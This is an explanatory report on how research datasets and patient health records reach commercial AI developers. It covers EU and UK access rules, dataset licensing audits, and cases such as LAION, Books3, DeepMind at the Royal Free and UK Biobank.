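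A better question for borderline projects may be what the applicant would learn if the model failed. A study comparing three ways of detecting sepsis would still tell doctors something if none of them worked, whereas a company that only wants to raise its existing product's score by two points might have nothing to report.

### The permit

The applicant must have suitable expertise, explain the intended use and expected benefit, list everyone who would see the data, and describe its safeguards. The access body provides anonymous data unless the applicant shows that this would not be enough. The body may then provide individual records with codes in place of names. KEI's *Registration for Secondary Use Data Access under the European Health Data Space* distinguishes this procedure from a simpler data request, which suits someone who needs only statistics. For a data request, the access body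 does the calculation and the applicant never sees the records.

A permit lasts for as long as the project needs, up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. The access body publishes applications, and it must publish permits and refusals, with reasons, within 30 working days. Patients will therefore be able to see who has received health data and for what purpose.

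Users must also publish their results within 18 months of finishing the work. The Regulation sets maximum fines for several breaches, but not for failure to publish. Access bodies can still exclude a user for up to five years, and member states must set their own penalties.

### Inside the secure processing environment

Approved users analyse the records in a secure processing environment, a controlled computing facility that only people named in the permit can enter. They do not receive a copy, and the facility logs what they do. Users may not give anyone else access, so a university cannot share the records with a commercial partner unless the permit names the partner's staff.

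Users may bring their own datasets into the facility if they describe them in the application. They may take out only non-personal data, such as averages or anonymous tables, and the access body checks each download first. The Regulation's download rules do not mention trained models. It is harder to decide whether a model is non-personal, because its weights may retain details of individual patients.

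A company that extracts personal data from the facility can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to the uses banned in Article 54. Other use outside the permit carries a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover.

### The patient's opt-out

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. The opt-out applies to both public and commercial users, and even to requests for anonymous statistics. But it does not affect permits that the access body has already issued. If a patient opts out in 2030, a project approved in 2029 could keep using their records until 2039, or perhaps 2049 if the access body extends the permit.

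Member states may pass laws that override the opt-out. Only public health bodies, others with public health tasks, and those acting for a public authority can use such an override, and only if they cannot get the data in time by other means. They must also need the data for one of the first three purposes or for research of important public interest, such as research into a rare disease. A university studying a common illness on its own initiative therefore could not ignore a patient's opt-out, although it could ignore a publisher's.

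How many people opt out may depend on how they feel about commercial use. *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space* (2025) reports interviews with 16 experts, several of whom worried that companies would profit from patients' data and then charge those patients high prices for medicines. One expected a large number of opt-outs. Because the study interviewed experts rather than patients, it shows that some people preparing the system have this concern, but not how many patients share it.

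### A start-up, an AI company and a university

Suppose a start-up in Lyon wants 200,000 patients' blood tests and diagnoses to train a model that detects kidney disease early. Research under (e) is the right purpose, even though the start-up plans to sell the model to hospitals. The start-up should say what it wants to find out, for instance whether the model detects disease earlier than doctors do now, and test the model on data from hospitals that supplied no training data. It must explain why anonymous data would not be enough. If it also wants genetic data, it has to wait until 2031.

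This application should succeed if the start-up has the expertise and safeguards. A later one might be more difficult, because if the start-up returns in two years for fresh records just to keep the product accurate, the project may no longer be research. Andacheh and colleagues suggest that a developer can then use (f), improvement of care, to update a tool already in use.

Suppose an American AI company wants ten million health records to improve its next general-purpose model. The company is not eligible for access, but its Irish subsidiary is. The access body should still refuse, because a general model is not health research and the company could not easily show that it needs each type of record for a specific health purpose. Nor could it rely on (f) by calling the project an improvement of care, because the guideline excludes projects whose aim is AI innovation. The secure environment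 is also a practical obstacle, since the company would have to bring its training data and enormous computing power to the records.

A narrower application could succeed. The subsidiary might ask for 50,000 records to test whether the company's chatbot misses dangerous drug combinations, and promise to publish the results. This is a safety question whose answer would benefit doctors. The company would also learn how to improve its chatbot, which the rules allow.

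The most difficult application comes from a university. Suppose the same company gives a Dutch university €5 million to train a model that reads hospital discharge letters. The university has a good protocol, ethics approval and qualified staff. On paper, its application is stronger than the start-up's, and company funding is no reason to refuse it.

The access body should ask what the company gets in return. Andacheh and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if a funder wants the raw data or influence over the analysis or results. Under the Regulation, the company's engineers cannot see the records unless the permit names them, but nothing prohibits the university from showing the company its results before anyone else. The Regulation also does not list funding among the details that every application must include. The Commission must publish the application form by March 2027 and could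 add a question about sponsors and what they have been promised.

If the contract gives the company the only copy of the model, the university is doing product development for a sponsor that might have found it harder to get a permit itself. The university's status is not decisive under the purpose test, but the test depends on the access body looking beyond a well-written protocol.

### The British public-benefit test

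The Regulation does not apply in the United Kingdom, and British applicants to an EU access body need the same kind of Commission decision as American applicants. Britain has no list of purposes for which only public bodies can use its own records. Companies and universities apply on the same basis, and the people in charge of the data decide whether the proposed use would benefit the public.

By law, NHS England, which holds national health datasets, may release them only for purposes connected with health care, adult social care or the promotion of health. A company must explain how its project would benefit patients or the health service, and a purely commercial purpose is not enough. Under 2022 guidance from the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, a company may profit if the public benefit is proportionate. The European rules require research to have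 a benefit but set no test for how the company and the public will share it. The English test is fairer to patients, but officials must apply it before the research begins, so they are largely guessing.

Researchers who want identifiable records without patients' consent also need approval from the Health Research Authority, which takes independent advice on whether the work serves a medical purpose and either is in the public interest or would improve care. NHS policy is to provide most research access through secure environments like those planned in the EU. Patients can opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning, but the English opt-out, unlike the European one, does not cover anonymous data.

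UK Biobank, a charity, holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, who agreed when they joined that companies could use it. Researchers from universities, charities and companies anywhere in the world can apply if their work is health-related and in the public interest. They pay a fee, may not try to identify participants, and must publish their findings and return their results so that others can use them. UK Biobank does not claim ownership of researchers' inventions. Since 2024 it has moved researchers from downloading the data to using its own online platform.

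The start-up in Lyon could apply to UK Biobank now instead of waiting until 2029, and could get genetic data as well. The AI company would face the same obstacle as in the EU, because building a general-purpose model is not health-related research. The university would have to show a public benefit whoever paid for the project.

Drug companies that paid to sequence part of the UK Biobank volunteers' genomes received a limited period of exclusive use before the data went to other researchers. Under the EU's copyright rules, such early access would matter only if the companies also controlled UK Biobank. Under a public-benefit test, the question can instead be whether a few months' delay is reasonable for data that every approved researcher will eventually get.

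In April 2025 the UK government and the Wellcome Trust announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service, which is meant to let researchers apply for NHS data in one place instead of asking several organisations for permission. The EU's single application is supposed to do something similar across borders.

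## How datasets made for research reached commercial AI developers

Researchers who collected web pages, photographs, videos and books over the past two decades mostly put them online or published lists of links to them, and companies then trained AI models on this material. The European Health Data Space, by contrast, is designed to keep patients' records inside a controlled facility.

On 30 September 2022 Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer, published an essay called *AI Data Laundering* on his blog, Waxy.org. He criticised technology companies for routinely using datasets and models that universities and non-profits had built for research, sometimes with the companies' own funding. A day earlier, Meta had announced Make-A-Video, which generated short videos from written descriptions. Baio pointed out that much of its training footage came from a dataset that academics had collected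 from Shutterstock, a stock footage agency. He argued that the researchers could defend their copying as academic and the company could say it had not collected the data, which left the artists with nobody to hold responsible.

A case can fit some parts of this argument and not others, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one:

- Who paid for the work?
- Who controlled it?
- Who got the results first?
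- Did the licence terms change on the way?
- Could the company lawfully have done the same thing itself?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the research body saved the company some work but did not give it a legal privilege.

| Dataset | Who made it | Contents | Some companies that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (since 2007) | A non-profit | More than 250 billion web pages | OpenAI, Meta |
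| MegaFace (2016) | University of Washington | 4.7 million photos of 672,000 people | NtechLab, Google |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | Microsoft | About 10 million photos of 100,000 people | IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba |
| Books3 (2020) | An independent developer | 196,640 books | Meta, Anthropic |
| WebVid (2021) | Researchers led from the University of Oxford | Links to 10.7 million captioned video clips | Meta |
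| LAION-5B (2022) | A non-profit | Links to 5.85 billion captioned pictures | Stability AI |

### Stability AI, LAION and the Munich group

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, fits Baio's argument most closely. LAION supplied the links to the training images. A computer vision group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich designed the model with a researcher at Runway, a New York start-up. Stability AI, a London company, provided the computers for training.

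The Munich group had published the underlying method in December 2021, with German public funding. Training the version that became famous took 150,000 hours of processor time on rented machines in the United States. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, put the market price of that time at about $600,000. The group released the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use, and Stability sold access to the model through its website. In October 2022 the company raised $101 million.

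It is less clear who paid for the dataset. In 2022 Mostaque called himself "the biggest backer of LAION", according to Moreno. Artists who sued Stability alleged that he had funded the dataset and that LAION's team included engineers from Stability and Google. They also said in their complaint that he walked back his comment after they sued. LAION, Stability and Google did not respond to Moreno's questions. When LAION announced the dataset in March 2022, it thanked Stability and two other companies for computing resources.

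Stability did not fully control the model either. In October 2022 Runway published a newer version, and Stability asked the site hosting it to take it down, then withdrew the request. Runway's chief executive replied that Runway and the university had created the model and that Stability had donated computing power. Stability did get to use the model early, letting thousands of testers try it a few weeks before the public release. After the release, anyone could download the weights, including Stability's competitors.

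Stability might have been allowed to build the dataset itself in Germany, since the Hamburg appeal court held that the general exception covered LAION's copying. It probably could not have done so legally in Britain. The training took place on machines in the United States, so its legality there depends on fair use, regardless of who designed the model.

Working with researchers did not protect Stability from lawsuits. The artists sued Stability and did not name LAION as a defendant.

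### WebVid and Meta's video generator

An Oxford-led group collected WebVid to train software that finds a video matching a written query. The first version, in 2021, had about 2.5 million clips, and the group later expanded it to 10.7 million. The dataset contained captions and links to Shutterstock's preview clips, many of which had a visible watermark.

Meta's Make-A-Video paper listed its data sources: 2.3 billion captioned pictures from LAION, ten million clips from a Microsoft dataset of YouTube videos, and WebVid. Like LAION's dataset, WebVid contained only links, so Meta could not say that Oxford had done all the copying. There is no public evidence that Meta paid for WebVid, influenced it or got early access to it.

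Meta did not release Make-A-Video or sell access to it in 2022, so the project was still corporate research when Baio wrote. The UK exception might have covered Oxford's copying, but not a company's work on a product. In the United States, Meta would have had to rely on fair use whether or not a university was involved.

In January 2023 Shutterstock announced an expanded agreement that let Meta use its pictures, videos and music to train AI. In February 2024 WebVid's makers withdrew the dataset after Shutterstock sent them a cease-and-desist letter. The academic dataset had given companies free access to a catalogue whose owner sold licences for AI training. This is the kind of harm Baio described, even if nobody at Oxford or Meta intended it.

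### Books3

In October 2020, Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released Books3, a collection of books from the pirate library Bibliotik. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on two book collections that it did not identify, and Presser said he wanted independent developers to have something comparable. EleutherAI, then a volunteer group of AI researchers, included Books3 in The Pile in December 2020.

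Meta named Books3 as a source when it published its first Llama model in February 2023. One of Anthropic's founders downloaded Books3 in early 2021, according to the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Neither company is known to have paid Presser or EleutherAI to assemble it.

The EU and UK research exceptions would not have covered these books, because both require lawful access. The American ruling on Anthropic's pirated books did not depend on the downloader's status. Passing through a research collection did not make the books any more lawful to copy, but it made them easier to find and put them in a format suitable for training. Anthropic also downloaded books directly from pirate sites, so it did not need a research collection to get them.

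In August 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, got the site hosting Books3 to remove it. By then several companies had trained models on it.

### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, before large language models existed. By 2020, about 410 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in GPT-3's training collection came from Common Crawl. The organisation later told the U.S. Copyright Office that its archive was the primary training dataset for every large language model.

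Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Moreno in January 2024 that Elbaz had been its only patron. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given $250,000 in 2023. The donations came three years after GPT-3, so they don't show that either company commissioned the archive, but they give Common Crawl a reason to keep AI developers satisfied.

Large companies can crawl the web themselves, and several do. Using Common Crawl saves time and money, but the same pages are available to every competitor. Tinglong Dai, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Moreno that such datasets would matter less in the long run because a developer cannot beat its competitors with data they all have.

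Common Crawl's terms of use forbid infringing anyone's intellectual property, but users do not have to click to accept them. Skrenta said the crawler obeys robots.txt, stays out of paywalled areas and takes one page every five seconds. The *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to stop archiving its site, and Skrenta said Common Crawl complied.

Opt-outs can fail without anyone deliberately breaking a rule. If a newspaper's robots.txt file blocks OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's, OpenAI could still get the same articles from Common Crawl's archive. A newspaper that blocks both crawlers today may still have ten years of articles in older editions of the archive. Developers can avoid this if they check each site's current opt-out before training.

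### MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M

The University of Washington took the photographs in its MegaFace dataset from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. It used them in a public contest for face recognition software, which companies entered openly. NtechLab, a Russian company, beat an entry from Google in the first round in 2015. The first MegaFace paper acknowledged funding from Samsung, Google and a joint programme of Intel and the US National Science Foundation.

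*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that 69% of the images in MegaFace carried Creative Commons licences that prohibited commercial use, and that papers citing the dataset show companies had obtained it. A citation from a company laboratory does not prove that the company used the photographs in a product, but the university had no practical way to check what a company did after downloading them.

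Microsoft collected photographs of celebrities, and of many writers and academics who were not especially famous, and published them as the MS-Celeb-1M dataset. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that IBM, Nvidia, Alibaba and other companies had cited the dataset in their papers.

Microsoft took the dataset down that year. It told the newspaper it had done so "because the research challenge is over", according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020). A group at Imperial College London then offered a cleaned version of the photographs as training data for a 2019 contest, along with trained models. Other people shared the original through a file-sharing network.

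The data laundering argument fits MS-Celeb-1M poorly, because Microsoft is a company and had no research status to pass on to commercial developers. The case shows that a non-commercial licence does little to prevent commercial use once thousands of strangers have the files.

### Use after withdrawal

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happened to MS-Celeb-1M and two other face and person recognition datasets. The other two were DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of people at Duke University that its creators also withdrew in 2019, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was still available. The researchers collected 946 papers that cited the datasets or versions derived from them, and read a sample to see which had used the data.

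In a 20% sample of papers, researchers found 73 uses of DukeMTMC, as well as 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, the year after Microsoft withdrew it. If the rest of the papers were similar, the true totals would be about five times as high, and probably higher still because the researchers knew they had missed some derivatives.

They also examined 21 public code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, while the other 18 used licences that allowed commercial use. Anyone could therefore download a model trained on the photographs without seeing Microsoft's terms.

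It was harder to find out whether companies put such models into products. Peng and colleagues found 14 online discussions in which developers asked whether they could use models trained on non-commercial data. One person replied that nearly everyone assumed the data licence did not apply to the model, because it would be "extremely inconvenient" if it did. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, wrote that the weights "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but added that there was no official answer.

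The researchers called this part of their evidence tentative and anecdotal. The fourteen discussions show that some developers ignored the restriction or didn't understand it, but they don't show how many did. Most of the study covers published research, so it provides little evidence about products.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, down from 21 in an earlier check. The investigators searched Google because searching GitHub for the dataset names had found nothing useful. This search would miss a project that used the photographs under another name, so the lower count may not mean that use fell.

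### What happens to licence terms

Six well-known datasets cannot show how often restrictions disappear. Larger audits compare the licences attached to thousands of datasets and models.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The team traced each dataset back to its creators and compared the licence they gave it with the one shown on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers download datasets and models.

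More than 70% of the datasets had no licence listed on those sites. The team found many of the creators' missing licences by searching papers and project pages, which reduced the share with no known licence to 30%. Of the Hugging Face licence labels they analysed, 66% put the dataset in a different category of use from the creator's licence, often a more permissive one.

The audit covered popular datasets selected by experts, not a random sample, and it accepted what creators said about licensing. Mahari and colleagues warn that a creator may not own the material in a dataset, so even a correctly copied licence may not give a company the right to use that material. A follow-up audit in December 2024, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, tried to measure that problem in nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than 33% had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80%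 of the content in widely used text, speech and video datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models to applications. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, then searched for code that used any of 9,112 popular models, checking that each program ran the model and didn't just mention it. Models trained on datasets with non-commercial licences kept that type of licence only 20.7% of the time, and applications built on non-commercial models kept the restriction 6.7% of the time.

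These figures do not mean that 93% of the applications broke the law. An application's licence may cover only the programmer's own code, while the model keeps its own terms. It is also unclear whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. Jewitt and colleagues wanted rules that software could apply to every case, and accepted that lawyers might judge some cases differently. Many of the applications may also be hobby projects that never earned money. The study does show that a company choosing a model by its label will usually see no sign of a restriction further up the chain.

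Even permissive licences have conditions, such as passing on the licence text and the names of the copyright owners. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an audit of whether those notices survive, based on 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. All three carried one of the common permissive licences in only 28,724 of the chains, about 23%, so developers who want only those licences throughout a chain have a limited choice.

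Sometimes a dataset's curators state a restriction but leave it out of the licence. The curators of CommonPool, a 2023 collection of links to captioned pictures, say they intend it for academic research and do not condone using it to train deployed models. But *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that they released the links under a licence that allows commercial use. People have downloaded CommonPool and related datasets 2.2 million times. Some of those who reported technical problems said they were downloading CommonPool for a company, but nobody knows whether those companies wanted it for research or for a product.

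### The evidence of intent

Companies have clearly used datasets that researchers made, and restrictions on the data often disappear before it reaches the companies. To show data laundering in the strict sense, a critic would also need evidence that a company used a research body because the law treated that body more favourably than the company. A contract or internal message written before the data collection began could show this.

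The evidence about Stability and LAION comes closest, because the company supplied computers and its chief executive boasted of his support. Kneschke's chat about early access for a donor is further evidence, but a sponsor may want a dataset quickly for ordinary commercial reasons. None of the other cases has comparable evidence.

Commercial developers used research datasets mostly because they were free, ready to use and familiar to engineers, many of whom had used them at university. Meta named WebVid and Books3 in its papers, which suggests that it was not trying to hide where its data came from.

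Some companies may still have deliberately used universities to shield themselves from liability. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that developers often do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot look for such arrangements, and a company that had planned one would be unlikely to announce it. Whether the company planned it or just never checked the licence makes little difference to a photographer whose pictures end up in a commercial model.

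### Agreements with libraries

AI companies also get material through agreements with the libraries that hold it. In March 2025 the University of Oxford announced a five-year collaboration with OpenAI. Bodleian Libraries' *Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education* describes a pilot project to digitise out-of-copyright material, including 3,500 dissertations from 1498 to 1884, and make it searchable for readers worldwide. OpenAI paid for the pilot. According to Bodleian Libraries' *Bodleian Digitisation Research project*, the team captured about 125,000 images of dissertations and tested whether AI could transcribe them and improve the catalogue.

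In September 2026 *The Guardian* reported on internal documents about the project. According to *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (The News International, 2026), one document stated that the Bodleian material "has been used to populate the OpenAI training set". The 2025 announcement had not explicitly mentioned this use, but Oxford denied hiding it from staff and the public. Its spokesperson said the material was modest in scale and out of copyright, and that OpenAI's use was not exclusive. OpenAI said it was important for its technology to reflect different cultures and histories. Some staff, including members of the library's governance committee, worried about the university's reputation.

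If Oxford is right about the copyright, OpenAI needed access to Oxford's copies but no exemption, because any company may copy a book once its copyright has expired. However, the project page dates the dissertations to the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which does not match the dates in the announcement, and a twentieth-century dissertation could still be under copyright.

OpenAI also got the material first. When the story appeared, OpenAI had already put the digitised texts in its training set, while Oxford said it would begin publishing them in the next few months. "Not exclusive" therefore did not mean that everyone would get access on the same day. The delay matters less for old dissertations than it would for a current medical database.

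Three days after The News International's report, Bodleian Libraries (2026) published an AI policy that promises due diligence on significant AI partnerships and clear information about how the library allows others to use its collections. The policy was probably not a response to the report, because the library had consulted widely within the university before publishing it. If the library had provided such information in March 2025, there would have been much less to report.

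In June 2025, Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative, which Microsoft and OpenAI support with donations, released nearly a million out-of-copyright books explicitly as AI training data. The collection spans 254 languages and contains 242 billion tokens, equal to about 1.6% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.

When OpenAI first approached the Boston Public Library, the library made clear that anything it digitised would be for everyone, its head of digital services told Fortune (2025). OpenAI helps pay for scanning and project management but has no exclusive rights, according to NPR's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive*. OpenAI told NPR that it benefits "like others" from such work. A small library can use this arrangement to digitise books it could not otherwise afford to scan.

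Public institutions can also charge for their material. Milmo (2026) reported in *AI systems could use Met Office and National Archives data* that British ministers plan to license content from national museums and libraries for AI. Licensing could earn the institutions money and let them set terms for how companies use the material. But a university laboratory might be unable to afford a fee that OpenAI could easily pay.

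### Who else uses open datasets

Small developers would lose the most if researchers stopped publishing large datasets. Google can crawl the web and pay for licences on a scale that a five-person start-up or a university group probably cannot. EleutherAI used The Pile to train language models that anyone could download, while OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept its weights private. Helping small developers is a strong defence for publishing Common Crawl and LAION, but a weak one for Books3, because needing books does not give a developer a right to pirated ones.

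Openness also lets outsiders find problems. *Large image datasets* (2020) criticises ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but credits its curators with letting others examine it, unlike the owners of secret datasets. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found serious problems in an early LAION dataset but credited LAION for publishing it. The paper favoured a stricter licence to limit use outside research. Such a licence would let auditors continue their work, but it would shut out small companies as well as large ones, and the licence audits suggest that many users would ignore it.

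Peng and colleagues mention a concern that researchers have raised about several image collections that are no longer available: withdrawing a dataset can make it harder to study systems that companies have already trained on it. In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Stability and other companies had trained on parts of LAION-5B by then, and anyone who had downloaded the old list of links could keep using it.

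## Health data partnerships between public institutions and companies

In the best-known agreements, a hospital, university or charity gave a company access to health records. Critics make three complaints that are often merged: the institution stretched the purpose for which it held the data, one company gained an exclusive advantage, and nobody told the patients. A ban on commercial use would address only some of these complaints.

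### The Royal Free and DeepMind

On 30 September 2015, the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs hospitals in London, agreed to let Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind process its patients' records. According to Inside Privacy, these were partial records on about 1.6 million people treated in the previous five years, and they included identifying information. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury.

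The trust claimed it was sharing the records for direct care. British hospitals can rely on patients' implied consent for that, since someone who has a blood test expects the laboratory to see the sample. But DeepMind was still testing whether the app was safe, and most of the 1.6 million people had no kidney injury. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, told the trust in 2017 that patients would not reasonably have expected this use.

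In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law. Its failings included not adequately informing patients about the test, according to the ICO's press release, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017). The ICO did not fine the trust, as the law firm Allen & Overy points out, but required it to sign an undertaking to change its practices. Lewis Silkin (2017), another law firm, used the case to argue for assessing privacy risks before a project starts.

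DeepMind could develop its product in a hospital, but had no right to use the records for its own purposes. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an independent review cleared the company because it had only processed data on the hospital trust's behalf. Legal responsibility therefore fell on the trust, a public body. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but lost in the Court of Appeal in December 2024 because he could not show that each of them had a viable claim.

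### The University of Chicago and Google

In December 2016 the University of Chicago agreed to give Google the records of every adult its hospital had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Google wanted to train models that predict medical events, such as a patient's return to hospital. The university removed names but left in the dates of treatment and doctors' free-text notes. The resulting study, published in 2018, covered about 114,000 patients from the Chicago hospital and one in San Francisco.

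The legal basis for sharing the records was research. American health privacy law lets a hospital share records for research without each patient's permission if an ethics board approves, or if the hospital removes certain identifiers and the recipient signs a data use agreement. Patients had also signed a form accepting that research might have commercial value and that they would not receive any of that value. However, the university had separately promised to get written permission before selling anyone's medical information.

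Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued. He argued that Google could identify the patients by matching treatment dates with location data from their phones, though he did not allege that it had done so. He also argued that the university had sold his records. Google paid no money for them, but it gave the university a perpetual licence to use its trained models for "internal non-commercial research purposes".

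In *Dinerstein v. Google* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020), Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer thought Dinerstein had a plausible case that the university sold patient data. She reasoned that payment can take forms other than money, and saw no reason why a licence that the university could use only for non-commercial research would not count. She still dismissed the case because Dinerstein had not shown a financial loss. The appeals court agreed with the result in July 2023. According to Justia's summary, *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), the judges found none of his alleged injuries plausible, concrete and imminent enough for a federal lawsuit.

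Neither ruling required the university or Google to change anything. No court made a final decision on whether the exchange was an unlawful sale, and patients in a similar position would have to show a different kind of harm for a court to decide that question.

The agreement restricted Google to specific research activities, but Google had applied in 2017 for a patent on a system that predicts medical events from health records. A research-only condition may do little to limit commercial use if the recipient can publish a study and patent the method.

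### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

The main complaint about Memorial Sloan Kettering's deal with Paige.AI was that it was exclusive. The hospital, a non-profit cancer centre in New York, licensed images of 25 million tissue slides, collected over decades, to the start-up, which was developing software to diagnose cancer. The licence was for eight years, according to the NYS Science & Technology Law Center, and the hospital got about 9% of the company in return.

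ProPublica and *The New York Times* revealed in September 2018 how closely Paige and the hospital were connected. One of Paige's three founders sat on the executive committee of the hospital's board, another chaired the hospital's pathology department and the third headed one of its laboratories. Three other board members had invested in the company. The hospital had not invited competing bids or commissioned an independent valuation of the archive. Federal law did not specifically require either step, but a charity must be able to show that it has not sold assets to insiders cheaply.

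Memorial Sloan Kettering relied on consent for patients who had agreed to sharing. Typically, 30% to 40% did not agree, and staff were to remove all personal health information from their images and notes. An ethics board had approved the project. In response to the criticism, the hospital stressed that the slides themselves never left its premises and that everyone with a stake in Paige was barred from hospital decisions about the company.

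No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the deal, but ProPublica reported that in January 2019 the hospital made permanent a ban on board members investing in start-ups it had helped to found. A law firm then examined 25,000 documents and interviewed 36 people about the hospital's wider ties to industry. According to Advisory Board (2019), the firm found "a number of instances of serious noncompliance" with conflict-of-interest policies.

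Paige kept the data. In August 2025, Tempus (2025) announced that it was buying Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in Tempus shares, and cited Paige's dataset of almost seven million digitised slides as one reason. A 9% stake would have been worth about $7.3 million at that price, but later funding rounds had probably reduced the hospital's stake below 9%.

The European copyright rule on decisive influence would fit this case poorly, because the people running the non-profit owned part of the company, not the other way round.

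### UK Biobank and insurers

UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers agreed to let companies use their data for health research, but it is disputed whether they agreed to let insurers use it. In November 2023 *The Observer* found that the charity had given data to insurance consultancies and technology firms several times between 2020 and 2023 (Das, *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*). One of them, ReMark International, wanted hospital records and smartwatch data to develop an algorithm that predicts disease and death. Approved researchers paid between £3,000 and £9,000 for access.

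When UK Biobank was announced in 2002, its organisers promised that insurers would not get even anonymised data, and the promise stayed on the website until February 2006. UK Biobank said the promise no longer applied because volunteers had received new information when they enrolled. The new leaflets and consent forms allowed private firms to do health-related research, but they did not mention insurers or correct the earlier promise, so volunteers who remembered it had no reason to think it had lapsed.

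Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* (2023) quotes the charity's chief executive, Rory Collins, calling the article "extremely misleading". There was no suggestion that an insurer had used the data to decide anyone's policy. The Information Commissioner's Office was considering the matter when the article appeared.

UK Biobank later changed its policy anyway, and has refused applications from insurance companies since January 2025, according to its *Participant newsletter 2024/25*. The privacy campaign group medConfidential complains in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the charity buried the change in a newsletter, and questions whether practice has changed. The newsletter does direct readers to a fuller explanation on the charity's website. A better reason for doubt is that a ban on "insurance companies" might not cover the firms *The Observer*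 identified, which were a consultancy and a technology company serving insurers.

### UK Biobank data for sale on Alibaba

UK Biobank's most serious known leak came from universities and other academic bodies. In April 2026 the charity found its data for sale on Chinese shopping sites owned by Alibaba. Murray (2026) told MPs in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that at least one of the three listings appeared to contain data on all 500,000 volunteers. The data did not include names, addresses or contact details, and the government did not believe anyone had bought it before Alibaba removed the listings.

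UK Biobank traced the data to three academic institutions that had broken their contracts, and it suspended their access. It also closed its research platform to everyone else and referred itself to the ICO. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, says an independent security company has since approved the platform. UK Biobank planned to readmit researchers in stages and was then waiting for permission from the government and the NHS bodies that control the data.

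All three institutions would have passed a status test. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, stress that accredited institutions had obtained the data legitimately before somebody misused it. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that the core problem was the unauthorised movement of data after approval rather than commercial involvement as such.

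### Foresight and the COVID-19 records

Foresight is an AI model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Researchers trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, which NHS England had made available for research on COVID-19. They started from Meta's Llama 2 and worked inside NHS England's secure environment. No company is known to have received the records.

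Doctors' organisations objected after University College London publicised the project in May 2025. General practitioners had supplied much of the data for pandemic research, and the organisations doubted that this purpose covered training a model with much wider possible uses. They also said that nobody had consulted them. NHS England paused the project.

The research team described its work in a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that the team had no basis for announcing success, because before the pause it had not asked for any results to be checked and released. medConfidential also says that the ICO regards the records as personal data even without names. It campaigns against uses like this one, and it says the project was stopped "for breaking the rules", a harsher description than "paused".

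### What a non-commercial condition would have prevented

| Case | Purpose stretched | Exclusive advantage | People not told | Would a ban on commercial use have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Free and DeepMind | Yes, testing treated as care | No evidence | Yes | Only the company's involvement |
| Chicago and Google | Disputed | Not shown | The form mentioned research but not Google | Probably, if it covered product development |
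| Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI | Disputed | Yes | Many did not know | Yes |
| UK Biobank and insurers | Disputed | No | Not about insurers | Yes |
| UK Biobank and Alibaba | Yes, in breach of contract | No | Only afterwards | No, the contracts already forbade it |
| Foresight | Yes, according to doctors | No | Yes, according to doctors | No |

A ban on commercial use stops data from being used beyond its original purpose only when the new use is commercial. If the Royal Free had written Streams itself and tested it on the same 1.6 million records, it would still have been classing a test as patient care. Foresight drew complaints about this kind of reuse even though no company received any data.

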